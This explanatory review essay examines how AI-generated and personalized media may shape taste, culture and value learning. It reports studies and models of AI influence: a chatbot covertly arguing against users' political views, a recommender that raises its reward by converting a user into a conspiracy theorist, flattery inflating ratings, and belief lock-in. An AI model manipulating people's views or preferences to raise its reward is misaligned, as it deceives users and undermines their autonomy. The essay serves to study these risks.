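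*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested AI persuasion over a much longer period. The researchers built their own chatbot, which 3,160 American voters used for ordinary tasks for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other groups used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, members of one of these groups each had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

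The covert arguments moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance. The open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader scale of three questions, the covert effect was just large enough to detect. A side experiment, in which people discussed social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably, included a follow-up:

| What the chatbot did | When people answered | Shift in standard deviations |
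|---|---|---|
| Argued covertly for eight weeks | End of the eight weeks | 0.034 |
| Argued openly in one conversation | Straight after it | 0.36 |
| Presented social media favourably | Shortly after | 0.168 |
| Presented social media favourably | Three weeks later | 0.101 |

The covert effect was small partly because the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned. When it did come up, the sentences about it came to a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. However, people whose earlier chats offered more openings for the subject received over twice as many persuasive messages and were no more persuaded.

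There are also signs that the covert effect fades. It was 0.099 among people whose conversations gave an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.059 among those whose conversations gave one in the seven days before it. This comparison is only suggestive, because the groups depend on what people chose to talk about. The effect of the open conversation might have shrunk too, but nobody measured it again.

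### From political views to taste

These results are only a rough guide to the effects of generated entertainment. A chatbot can mention a policy only when it fits the conversation, whereas a generated song exposes the listener to its style throughout. Eight weeks of generated music would therefore involve far more exposure than eight weeks with Velez and colleagues' chatbot. People can also respond to an argument with a counterargument, but they have no obvious way to resist a chord progression they have begun to enjoy. On the other hand, musical tastes may be harder to change, since many people have loved the same bands since their teens, while few had firm views on basic income.

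Velez and colleagues' chatbot also argued against what people believed, whereas a personalized system usually goes along with its user. *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* (Zewe) describes a two-week study of 38 people in which stored profiles made language models more likely to agree with the participants. Users seem to welcome this. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,000 people in which participants preferred AI models that shared their opinions and considered them more persuasive.

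*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that people became less confident in their political beliefs after conversations in which an AI argued against them, with effects lasting up to 21 days. Conversations in which the AI supported their beliefs did not make them more confident. If taste works the same way, a generator that closely follows a listener's preferences may leave them mostly unchanged, while one that keeps reverting to its own default would be more likely to change them.

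### What lasts and what fades

Most of the evidence on media consumption suggests that people return to their earlier habits. The effects of Spotify's podcast recommendations shrank soon after the trial, Liang and Willemsen's starting playlists lost their influence within weeks, and lists that ChatGPT sorted for each person barely changed the variety of what people chose. None of these studies involved generated works, and all were short.

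The longest-lasting effects often involved something people kept, such as a belief about electronic music or a set of accounts to follow. In the social media experiment, about 60% of the shift in opinion remained after three weeks. These results suggest that generated media may change what people know and expect more durably than what they enjoy. Expectations could still strongly affect taste over several years, because people judge new works against what they are used to.

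The fall of "delve" is a different kind of reversal. People ended up using the word less than they had before its rise, perhaps because it had begun to make them sound like a chatbot. A recognizable AI style in music could become embarrassing in the same way. This would limit convergence on features people notice, but not on those they pick up without noticing.

Even if people's tastes would recover within a month of quitting a generator, culture may not stay varied, because people who never quit can keep making narrow choices for decades. A lasting change in taste would add another problem, because AI systems that learn from people's choices would be learning from tastes that AI had helped to form.

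### A trial that would settle it

No published trial seems to have given people generated entertainment for months and measured their taste after it stopped. A good trial could use two music models, A and B, with clearly different default styles. Researchers would randomly assign listeners to personalized songs from A, personalized songs from B, untailored songs from either model, or an ordinary streaming service. Everyone would listen for, say, five hours a week for six months.

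A study needs untailored groups to separate the effect of personalization from the effect of exposure. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people seek relationship advice from a chatbot for five days. They found that several changes in how people saw the chatbot came mainly from repeated use, whether or not it was personalized.

Before the trial, everyone would rate a varied set of unfamiliar songs twice, to show how much their ratings vary without exposure to the generators. The researchers would later turn off the generators and give listeners fresh accounts with no saved songs or viewing history. Listeners would rate new sets of unfamiliar songs a week, three months and a year after that, without knowing who or what had made them. They would also choose songs to keep from a fixed catalogue, so that the researchers could compare their ratings with real choices.

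Comparing the two models' listeners is a simple way to test whether taste has moved towards a provider's default. Suppose that three months after the trial, A's former listeners rate unfamiliar songs in style A an average of 6.4 out of 10 and songs in style B 6.0, while B's former listeners rate style A 6.1 and style B 6.3. The first group favours A by 0.4 points and the second favours B by 0.2, so the providers have moved the groups' preferences 0.6 points apart, provided that the groups gave similar ratings at the start. Ageing, general boredom with music and a hit that everybody heard that summer should affect both groups alike and cancel out.

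The same ratings would show whether tastes within each group had become more alike, and whether each person's tastes had narrowed. If the groups differed after a week but not after a year, the generators would have caused only a temporary change.

Such a trial would need about 1,570 people in each of two groups to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between them. Adjusting for people's initial tastes would lower that to about 1,130 per group if their ratings at the start and end had a correlation of 0.53, as openness scores taken twelve weeks apart did in Porcaro and colleagues' study. Streaming services already run experiments on millions of users, so recruiting enough people would probably be easier than persuading a company to wipe its customers' listening histories and keep them away from its generator for a year.

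## What does the theory of cultural evolution predict over many rounds of copying?

Even a year-long trial would follow each listener separately, but people get much of their taste from one another. Someone who comes to like a generated style may play it for friends, who may then write songs in it. Over many rounds, small effects can build up or cancel out. Researchers in cultural evolution study this with mathematical models and with experiments in which people copy one another in sequence.

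Cultural evolution theorists borrow three terms from biology. Variation is the existence of different songs, words or customs in a population. Transmission occurs when people copy these from one another, often with mistakes. Selection occurs when people adopt some variants more readily than others. A culture stays varied if new variants appear at least as fast as copying and selection remove old ones.

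### Whom people copy

Suppose 100 people each have a favourite song, and in every round each of them adopts the favourite of someone picked at random. Some songs disappear because, by chance, nobody copies them. The chance that two people picked at random have different favourites falls by only 1% a round, so it takes 69 rounds to halve, and longer in a bigger population.

Copying the majority makes preferences uniform much faster. Suppose a town has two songs, and in each round everyone asks three others and adopts the song most of them prefer. A song that starts with 60% of the town has 65% after one round, 72% after two and 97% after five. In a neighbouring town where the other song starts with 60%, that song takes over instead. Each town becomes uniform while the two towns grow further apart, much as different songs became hits in the separate worlds of Music Lab.

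People can also copy whoever seems successful. If each person looks at two others and adopts the better of their two methods, a superior method used by 1% of people spreads to 72% in seven rounds. Success is harder to judge in matters of taste, so people often copy those with prestige, as when fans dress like a singer.

The most common variant doesn't always stay the most common as people copy one another. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) describes copying experiments in which less common variants displaced more common ones because they fitted better with how people think.

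### Where AI enters

*Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) argues that AI now affects variation, transmission and selection. Its best example of new variation comes from the board game Go. In 2016, the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, helped by a move that it had estimated a human would make one time in 10,000. The quality of professional players' decisions had barely improved since 1950, but it rose sharply after that match. Players memorized the program's moves and also began to play moves unlike either AlphaGo's or earlier players'.

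What happened in Go may not happen in music, though. AlphaGo could improve by playing against itself because every game had a winner. Songs have no comparable measure of success, and language models learn mainly to reproduce what people have already written. They can still add variation by combining things that people rarely put together, such as an armchair and an avocado.

AI takes part in cultural transmission when a chatbot explains, summarizes or edits something. This could preserve knowledge that people would otherwise lose, including endangered languages. It could also erode the language of communities with little training data, because a model that edits their writing may replace expressions it handles badly. Brinkmann and colleagues note that biases in copying tend to grow stronger with repetition.

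Software that ranks by popularity selects among works roughly as a person does by copying the majority, and a collaborative filter resembles copying people with similar tastes. People also select among machines, through their ratings and their choice of products.

Brinkmann and colleagues see two possible outcomes. Market forces could leave a few dominant models and a less diverse culture, or personalization could produce a "Tower of Babel" in which people no longer share a picture of the world. They don't say which is more likely. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) still lists the effect of algorithms on cultural diversity as an open question.

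### A toy model of taste

A toy model can produce either outcome. It is an illustration with no data behind it. Suppose again that songs differ only in tempo. In every round, each person forms a new favourite tempo by averaging the favourites of two people picked at random, then adds a personal change. Averaging two independent values halves the variance. If V is the variance in people's favourites and M is the variance of the personal changes, the next round's variance is

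V′ = V/2 + M.

The variance in people's favourites settles at 2M, however varied people were at the start. If a typical personal change is 10 beats per minute, M is 100, and the standard deviation settles at about 14 beats per minute.

Now let a generator supply a share a of what each person learns from, while other people supply the rest. If the generator plays everyone the same song, it adds no differences between people, and

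V′ = (1 − a)²V/2 + M.

If it instead echoes each person's own previous favourite, then

V′ = [(1 − a)²/2 + a²]V + M.

| What the generator plays | Share of input (a) | Variance settles at |
|---|---|---|
| No generator | 0 | 2M |
| The same song for everyone | 0.5 | 1.14M |
| The same song for everyone | 0.8 | 1.02M |
| Each person's own earlier taste | 0.5 | 1.6M |
| Each person's own earlier taste | 0.8 | 2.9M |
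| Each person's own earlier taste | 1 | Never settles |

A generator can therefore homogenize taste or fragment it, depending on what it echoes and how strongly. When a is 1 and the generator echoes each person's own taste, variance grows by M every round. This happens because the generator replaces the contact with others that used to average out people's random changes, not because it pushes people apart.

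When the echo is weaker, with a below two thirds, people end up more alike than they would with no generator, even though the generator plays each of them exactly what they liked before. Each person's earlier taste enters the average as a third value, and averaging three values removes more variance than averaging two.

Giving everyone the same song can at most halve the variance, because people keep making their own changes. The variance would fall further only if M fell, perhaps because people accepted what the generator offered instead of experimenting. AI could also raise M by making experiments easier. If it doubled M, a common song with an a of 0.5 would leave a variance of 2.29 times the original M, more than there was without AI. A common song with an a of 0.5 also moves the average favourite halfway to the generator's tempo each round.

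Real generators probably fall between these extremes. If w is the weight on a person's own taste and the rest comes from the provider's default, as in the earlier tempo example, the formula becomes

V′ = [(1 − a)²/2 + a²w²]V + M.

Even if people learn only from the generator, w must exceed 0.71 to make them more varied than they would be without it. If a is 0.8, w must exceed 0.87. The spread of digital twins' answers suggested a w of about 0.5 to 0.6. At those values, personalized media would reduce variety at every level of use, though a music service that records people's reactions might reach a higher w.

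The toy model assumes that the population is very large, that anyone may learn from anyone, and that a, w and M are the same for everybody. It also assumes that people can blend what they copy, which works for tempo but not for traits that are either present or absent, such as a dragon in a story. No tempo is more appealing than another, so there is no selection. The model also leaves out lasting preferences that people return to, which would probably stop tastes from drifting apart forever in real life.

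### Why separate cultures can survive

The political scientist Robert Axelrod dropped the assumption that everyone mixes with everyone else. *The Dissemination of Culture* (1997) asks why differences persist if people become more alike whenever they interact. Axelrod simulated a grid of sites, each of which could represent a person or a village. Each site had a list of features, such as language and dress, and each feature took one of several values.

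At each step, the simulation picks a random site and one of its neighbours. The probability that they interact equals the fraction of their features that match. If they interact, the site copies one of the neighbour's features that differs from its own. Neighbours with four matching features out of five interact 80% of the time, while those with none never interact. The process stops when every pair of neighbours is either identical or has nothing in common.

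Several cultures can remain at the end, even though neighbours only ever become more alike. On a ten-by-ten grid with five features and ten possible values for each, about three separate regions survived on average. With 15 values there were about 20 regions, and with five values there was only one. More regions survive when there are more possible values because neighbours are then more likely to have nothing in common to start from. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (Jansson, 2026) describes a similar process in people, who filter what they learn by whether it fits what they already believe, and argues that such filters can produce echo chambers and polarized groups.

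In Axelrod's model, a generator that perfectly echoes its user would be like an identical neighbour. The user would have nothing to copy from it, so it would slow convergence without changing the final outcome. The same echo increases variety in the toy model only because its people keep making new changes, whereas Axelrod's sites only copy.

A generator with one output for everyone would be like an extra neighbour that all the sites share. With five features and ten equally common values for each, 41% of sites would share at least one value with it at the start. The rest could copy it only after picking up one of its values from another site. If the 41% converged on its output quickly, they might lose the values they shared with the remaining sites, which could then no longer copy from them. Some separate cultures might therefore survive even though the generator reaches everyone.

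However, the boundaries between regions are fragile. Two groups that had nothing in common can start copying each other again if they come to share one trait by chance, such as a fondness for the same song.

### When better averages slow progress

People copy skills as well as tastes. In 2004, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed a model in which everyone tries to learn from the most skilled person. Most learners fall short, but in a large population a few do better than the person they copied, and the next generation learns from them. Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) add AI to this process in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*.

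The model has two main parameters. α is how far a typical learner falls short of the best person, and β is how widely learners' results spread. If N people all learn from the same expert, the skill of the best person changes on average by

β(ln N + 0.58) − α

per generation. Zhong and colleagues compare people who use AI as a complement, for suggestions and guidance, with people who use it as a substitute, letting it produce most of the work. In one of their examples, complementary use reduces α by 20% and β by 5%, while substitution halves both. For 1,000 people with a starting α of 5 and β of 1, the formula gives these results:

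| How people use AI | Average learner, compared with the previous best | Best learner, compared with the previous best |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | −4.4 | +2.5 |
| As a complement | −3.5 | +3.1 |
| As a substitute | −2.2 | +1.2 |

Substitution gives the best average in any one generation but the slowest progress over time, because the few people who surpass their teacher do so by a smaller margin. In Zhong and colleagues' simulation, which began with 10% of people using AI, the complement population overtook the substitute population after 18 generations. But people compare themselves with those around them now, and when people in the simulation copied the AI habits of others who were doing better, substitution took over completely.

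Group selection can prevent this. If people are divided into groups, a group of complement users eventually outperforms a group of substitute users, and others start to copy its habits. People have to interact mostly within their own group, or substitution spreads into the groups first. In one example run, complementary use won when 85% of people's encounters were reserved for their own group. A broader set of simulations with different settings suggested that the figure has to be above 90%.

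The model assumes that AI reduces the spread of results, so it can't be evidence that this happens. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their model has little empirical support, and that even Henrich's original model is cited more often than tested. Their model includes only one AI system, and it ranks everyone on a single scale of skill, which suits boat design better than taste in songs.

The theory does suggest that some kinds of fragmentation are useful, because separate groups can try different things and later learn from whichever did best. Personalized media wouldn't necessarily provide this benefit. One person with private songs doesn't count as a group in this sense, because the people in Zhong and colleagues' groups learn from one another all the time.

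### Pictures that turn into lighthouses

People sometimes reconstruct what they learn instead of copying it exactly. Someone who retells a joke, for example, usually remembers the gist and fills in the rest from habit. According to cultural attraction theory, which Jansson summarizes, people's versions become similar because their reconstructions change what they learned in the same directions. The versions they tend towards are called attractors.

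Even a weak bias can decide the outcome after enough rounds of copying. Suppose a copier reproduces a picture's subject correctly 90% of the time and otherwise substitutes one of its own favourites. After ten rounds, 35% of chains have kept the original subject throughout, and after 100 rounds, only 0.003% have. More accurate copying slows this loss but doesn't change the end point, which depends only on the copiers' favourites. Guilbeault and colleagues describe a similar result in people. Large groups that invented categories for unfamiliar things arrived at much the same ones, although their members' biases were weak and varied.

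Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) tested copying between two AI models in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*. One model drew a picture from a text prompt, the other described the picture, and the first drew a new picture from that description. The loop ran for 100 rounds from each of 100 prompts, chosen to be as different as possible, at seven levels of randomness. The models did not learn during the process, so retraining on generated data can't explain the results.

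All 700 runs drifted away from their prompts. One began with a prime minister worrying over a peace deal, passed through a library and ended in an empty luxurious room with red furnishings. Hintze and colleagues sorted the final descriptions into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals and city streets at night. More randomness made the pictures change more from round to round but hardly affected where they ended up. Runs with other combinations of four image generators and four describers also converged. The choice of describer explained about 14% of the variation in how much the content changed at each step, compared with 0.2% for the choice of generator.

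The figure of 12 is less striking than it sounds, because the sorting method divides any collection into groups, and some of these are as broad as "natural landscapes and animals with dramatic lighting". Runs from very different prompts ended with pictures of the same few subjects, but they didn't all reach the same one. The end points aren't completely stable either. In tests of up to 1,000 rounds, some runs suddenly switched to another stock subject after several hundred rounds, according to a news release in Milton's *Asked to generate diverse pictures*.

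Quick settling alone would be weaker evidence. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) describes a similar loop in which, from the second round on, each picture generally resembled the one before it closely. This shows that a chain has stopped changing, but not whether chains from different starting points have arrived at similar pictures.

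Elgammal (2026) goes too far in *Visual elevator music* by taking the experiment of Hintze and colleagues as a sign that cultural stagnation is "already happening", because nobody in the loop could reject a dull picture or restore lost content such as the prime minister. Elgammal also points out that people lose details when they turn pictures into words. In experiments that the psychologist Frederic Bartlett began in the 20th century, people who reproduced stories and drawings from memory, one after another, also changed them to fit their own expectations.

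However, people in different places have different expectations, so their chains can lead to different results. Chains that pass through the same few models have fewer possible results. The models in this experiment are also several years old, and newer ones might describe a picture accurately enough to slow the drift considerably.

### Stories that pass through people and machines

In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (October 2026) put people into such chains. They split the writing of a short story into six steps: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. For each step, they gave a new person or a new copy of GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, only the writing prompt and the latest material. They analyzed 427 versions of stories, with contributions from 333 people.

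Raters gave the all-AI stories 5.10 out of 7 for creativity and the all-human ones 4.35. But the human stories were far more diverse, scoring 0.53 compared with 0.19 on a measure defined as one minus the average embedding similarity between stories from the same prompt. Story length doesn't seem to have distorted this measure, since it didn't correlate with diversity here. Two AI chains independently produced stories about a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for a dead daughter.

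The changes over time went the other way, with diversity falling by 0.11 in the human chains between the draft and the final version and rising by 0.024 in the AI chains. When a story strayed from the prompt, people often brought it back. For example, one draft was about a young man asleep on a bench, and the next person turned the scene into an AI's first moment of consciousness. The small increase in the AI chains may mostly reflect changes in wording, since 44% of the AI's coded changes and additions were paraphrases. People more often removed or transformed parts of the plot.

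In this experiment, the AI stories were alike because they started that way, while the human stories became more alike through copying. Two revisions are too few to show whether the human stories would eventually become as similar to each other as the AI stories were.

Li and colleagues also gave people one role in chains that were otherwise all AI:

| Human role | Human steps per chain | Diversity of final stories |
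|---|---|---|
| Planning | 1 | 0.36 |
| Writing the draft | 1 | 0.28 |
| Reviewing | 2 | 0.21 |
| Revising | 2 | 0.40 |

Variety from a human plan mostly survived the five AI steps that followed, while variety from a human draft faded faster. Human revisions added the most variety, but each chain had two of them, and they came last, so no AI step could reduce the variety afterward. They also seemed to lower average creativity to 4.54, though that difference could be due to chance. Human reviews made almost no difference to variety, because the AI decided what to do with the comments.

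For personalized media, this suggests that people keep their works different by supplying the ideas, and much less by reacting to finished works. Clicks and likes are more like reviews than plans. The comparison isn't exact, since a click is much less informative than a written review, but a generator can learn from thousands of clicks by the same person.

### Remix parties

Outside the laboratory, copying branches, and people choose what to build on. Artbreeder, an AI art website, posts a picture every day and invites users to remix it and one another's remixes with image generators. *Dynamics of collective creativity in AI art competitions* (Youngblood, Nusz and Simon, 2026) analysed 130,882 pictures from 368 of these "remix parties" over 13 months. It measured a picture's novelty by how unlikely it was, given the pictures and prompts from other parties.

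A picture one standard deviation more novel than average got about 4% more likes but about 1% fewer remixes, which are new pictures built from it. In evolutionary terms, remixes are a picture's offspring, so the pictures people like most may not be the ones that most influence later pictures. Simple pictures may be easier to modify, as drum breaks are in hip-hop, but the statistical model explains only 9% of the variation in remixes.

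Other results fit the toy model well. Pictures that combined more sources were less novel, as expected if mixing acts like averaging. Choosing sources that were further apart increased novelty a little, and writing an unusual text prompt increased it much more. The prompt is what people add themselves, like M in the toy model. Parties with more participants also produced more novel pictures.

Youngblood and colleagues conclude that the pictures converged on attractors such as steampunk scenes and alien architecture, but the evidence supports this only weakly. Novelty fell only very slightly as a party went on, and it had no clear link to how many remixes separated a picture from the original. Later pictures were closer to their own sources, which could just mean the edits were smaller. The researchers identified the attractors by looking over a map of the pictures. The study also had no comparison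 group of people remixing by hand, so it can't separate the generators' tendencies from the users' habits or from the effect of the instruction to "keep some aspect of the original".

### Culture that suits machines

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) predict in *Gradual Disempowerment* that if AI systems increasingly create, summarize and recommend culture, this will favour variants that those systems easily understand and pass on, or that benefit them. They consider this dangerous because culture has always depended on people to spread, so a custom that badly harmed the people who practised it tended to disappear along with their community. That limit would weaken if culture could spread without people.

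One example is Sydney, the hostile and emotional character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in some conversations in early 2023. People posted the conversations online, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce Sydney-like behaviour in models from other companies.

Kulveit and colleagues offer Sydney as an early illustration and do not test the prediction. The case shows that a pattern can pass from one model to another through human culture, but not that the pattern succeeded because machines could copy it easily. Sydney spread largely because people found the conversations fascinating. Companies also changed their models to suppress it, so human selection was still stronger.

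Other evidence is indirect. Lighthouses and cathedrals kept appearing in the image loops because one model could describe them and another could redraw them, but no people took part. "Delve" did spread from chatbots into human speech, but its decline suggests that people can reject a model's common outputs once they recognize them.

A better test would use pairs of stories that readers enjoy equally, where AI summaries keep what people like about one story but lose what they like about the other, perhaps because it depends on a pun or a dialect. Researchers could pass both stories through chains of people who retell them. In some chains, each person would work from the previous person's full text, and in others from an AI summary of it. If the easily summarized stories lasted longer only in the chains with summaries, that would be direct evidence of machine selection. The strength of this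 effect matters more for the future of culture than whether it exists, and the same experiment could measure how strong it is compared with people's own preferences.

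## What do AI systems learn about human values from such data?

Value learning means inferring what people want or value from their judgements or their behaviour, including their choices, so that an AI system can act on it. If generated media change people's choices, or only the options available to them, this evidence changes too.

*The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 95 papers on steering language models with human feedback. It found that researchers use "preferences" for anything from stylistic taste to principles of behaviour, and often don't make clear how preferences differ from values. In everyday use, values are stronger than preferences and guide a person's life. A liking for slow jazz is an aesthetic taste, while the belief that people should keep their promises is a moral value. A person can watch gangster films every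 night without approving of murder. Flawed data about taste therefore leads mainly to worse recommendations, unless a system treats taste as evidence about values or the same flaws affect data on moral judgements.

### From a choice to a want

Systems that learn from comparisons often use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each option x a score r(x). The chance that someone picks x over y is then

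P(x over y) = exp(r(x)) / [exp(r(x)) + exp(r(y))].

Two options with equal scores each win half the time, and an option that leads by one point wins 73% of the time. To learn the scores, the system works backward from people's choices. If people pick x over the other option 60% of the time, the system estimates that x leads by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points.

A single score can't represent disagreement. A 60% rate of choosing x could mean that everyone is nearly indifferent and picks x six times in ten, or that 60% of people love x and the rest hate it. These two populations need different media, but their pooled data look identical if each person makes only one choice.

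Inferring preferences from choices assumes that people have those preferences before the system acts and that their choices reveal them. Kirk and colleagues found that projects often also assume that preferences are stable and that everyone shares them. Yet most of the projects relied on fewer than 100 people to guide or evaluate the model, and in one, 20 people supplied 80% of the feedback. Streaming services have records from millions of people, but those records depend on what the service offered.

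### An even split that looks like 80 to 20

Suppose half of a service's listeners prefer genre A and half prefer genre B. Each listener accepts 90% of offers in their preferred genre and 60% in the other, so each genre has an overall acceptance rate of 75%. If the service offers A 80% of the time, every 100 offers lead to 60 plays of A and 15 of B. A then makes up 80% of plays, although listeners' tastes are evenly split.

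Acceptance rates correct this error, since users accept 75% of offers in both genres. But they can mislead when a recommender already tailors its offers. Suppose A's fans see A 95% of the time and B's fans see A 65% of the time, so that A still makes up 80% of all offers. Most offers of B now go to its fans, which raises B's acceptance rate.

| Offers | Acceptance rate for A | Acceptance rate for B |
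|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees A 80% of the time | 75% | 75% |
| A's fans see A 95% of the time, B's fans 65% | 78% | 86% |
| The same tailored offers, after weighting | 75% | 75% |

The last row uses inverse propensity weighting, which *Causal Inference in Recommender Systems* (2023) describes. It weights each response by one divided by the probability that the person would see that item, so responses to items the person was unlikely to see count for more. The service has to know or estimate those probabilities. Responses also depend on what else is on the screen. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) points out that an item can look unpopular because it tends to appear next to popular ones.

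Weighting can't undo a change in taste. If repeated exposure turns a fifth of B's fans into fans of A, 60% of listeners prefer A, and the acceptance rates become 78% for A and 72% for B. These figures accurately describe current taste, but nobody could tell from them that the service helped create it. If the service then offers each genre in proportion to its latest share of plays, A reaches 90% of plays after ten rounds, even if nobody else's taste changes.

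### Songs with one listener

Private works make the correction harder. A song generated for one person has no chance of reaching anyone else, so there are no other listeners' responses to give more weight to. People also have few rated items in common, which makes their ratings hard to compare. If Ana gives her private song five stars and Ben gives his three stars, Ana's song may be better, or she may just be a more generous rater.

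Systems can compare people by the features of works instead. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, analyses a model in which person i's score for a work x is

R_i(x) = λ_i · φ(x),

where φ(x) lists the work's features and λ_i lists how much person i cares about each. The system learns the features from everyone's choices and the weights from each person's own.

Kang proves that this works efficiently only if users are diverse enough. Together, their weights must cover every combination of features that could change which work is best for someone. The total loss from poor recommendations then stays bounded, however long the system runs. Otherwise, for a broad class of learning methods, the loss keeps growing at least logarithmically. For example, if everyone who liked fast songs liked loud ones just as much, a system couldn't learn to tell the two features apart from their choices,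 and it could recommend the wrong songs to someone who likes fast, quiet ones. If generated media made tastes more alike, it could therefore make the remaining differences harder to learn.

Practical results are mixed. Kang cites some studies in which personalized reward models did better than averaged ones and others in which the averaged models did as well or better.

### When a system can change what it measures

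A system that learns from people's reactions may also benefit from changing them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adapts the Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of repeated choice. In the standard version, the system acts at each step, the world changes, and a fixed reward function scores the result. In the paper's version, the scoring depends on the person's "cognitive state," which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and which the system's actions can change.

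In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob, who doesn't want them. Bob rates the first one −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one +100. Over three steps, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that maximizes the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step will convert him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained to maximize engagement over time implicitly have this objective.

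The obvious response is to count someone else's judgement than the converted Bob's, but whose? Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment and find that each can fail:

| Notion of alignment | What the system tries to satisfy | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's preferences at each moment | It can pay to make the person easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's preferences at the end | Earlier objections don't count, so the system has even more freedom to influence |
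| Initial reward | The person's preferences at the start | It can lock in early preferences or lead to a life the person comes to hate |
| Natural shifts reward | The preferences the person would have had without the system | It gives up on helping people develop further and can still cause unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Current preferences, without altering how they would naturally develop | The system may be able to do little or nothing |
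| Myopic reward | Current preferences, looking only one step ahead | The system can still use clickbait, and is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that somebody has judged correct | Somebody has to make that judgement, and the system may still push the person away from those preferences |
| ParetoUD | Every set of preferences the person could come to have, none of which may be worse off than if the system did nothing | Doing nothing may be the only option that qualifies |

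An example from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows how optimizing for initial reward, the preferences a person starts with, can fail. A man longs to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. Optimizing for final reward, the preferences a person ends up with, resembles the usual way of training chatbots on ratings, since people rate an answer after reading it, and flattery can raise the rating.

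These are toy examples in which the system already knows how preferences will change. They prove that each objective can fail, but don't show how often it would. A system with an incentive to change people also may not be able to, as the small effect of Velez and colleagues' covert chatbot suggests. But a generator has more options than a recommender, because it can produce whatever work would shift a taste.

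The same numbers can also describe something good. If Bob dislikes his first opera and loves every one after that, many people would say the system broadened his taste. Carroll and colleagues make the general point that a different story can reverse our judgement of the same mathematics. People may welcome such influence more readily on their taste than on their moral values, but the formulas don't distinguish between the two.

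### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will influence preferences and propose limits on that influence. They start from three axioms: preferences come in layers (short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values), they change over time, and people construct them through interaction. A system that distinguished these layers could treat a wish for an easy comedy tonight differently from a commitment to fairness.

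Under the proposal, a system would try to improve a person's well-being, as far as it can estimate it, within five constraints that Kanwal and Tran call meta-preferences:

- Inner coherence means that the system avoids causing lasting conflict between the layers.
- Reflective endorsement means that the person, looking back, would approve of what happened.
- Bounded influence limits how far and how fast the system shifts preferences.
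- Epistemic integrity means that the system doesn't add to the factual errors on which preferences rest.
- Empowerment under uncertainty means that the system keeps the person's options open when it is unsure what they want.

For bounded influence, let θ_t stand for a person's preferences at time t. The system's influence at that time is

Δ_t = d(E[θ_t with the system], E[θ_t under a baseline]),

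where d is a measure of distance and E is an average over the ways things could turn out. Each Δ_t must stay below one limit, and their sum below another. If a listener's favourite tempo would have stayed at 100 beats per minute but is now expected to reach 108, the influence at that point is 8.

Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that nobody can observe θ_t directly, that they don't set the limits, and that the right baseline is unclear. Using no intervention as the baseline protects people from manipulation, but it also preserves any addiction or prejudice they already have. Kanwal and Tran expect these difficulties to grow when many users influence one another.

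The formulas have other weaknesses. Δ_t compares averages, so it would show no influence from a system that was equally likely to raise or lower someone's favourite tempo by 30 beats per minute. Reflective endorsement relies on the person's final preferences, so a system could pass by changing them, much as under final reward, unless the limit on influence prevented this. Limiting influence on each person also doesn't protect variety. If the limit is five beats per minute, a generator can move one listener's favourite tempo from 110 to 115 and another's from 130 to 125, halving the difference between them while staying within both limits.

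### A chatbot that learns from its own users

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) suggests that when chatbots learn people's beliefs and repeat them back, a whole population may become confident in something false and stop responding to contrary evidence.

In one mathematical model, N − 1 people and one AI system estimate an unknown number. Each person takes noisy measurements. The AI combines everyone's estimates and announces the result, which people then combine with their own measurements. They treat the result as independent evidence, although it already contains their earlier estimates, so they count the same evidence twice. The AI then learns from these overconfident estimates, and the error grows.

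The outcome depends on trust. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives each person's estimate and λ₂ the weight each person gives the AI's. If

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1,

the group settles on a wrong number. With 100 people, it is enough for both weights to exceed 0.1. The condition looks even easier to meet in a large population, but Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as the group grows.

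This model applies only to questions with a right answer, so it fits a false belief about a vaccine but not a shared fondness for a song, which can't be false. The closest parallel for taste is a service that treats plays it caused as new evidence of what people like, as in the example of genres A and B.

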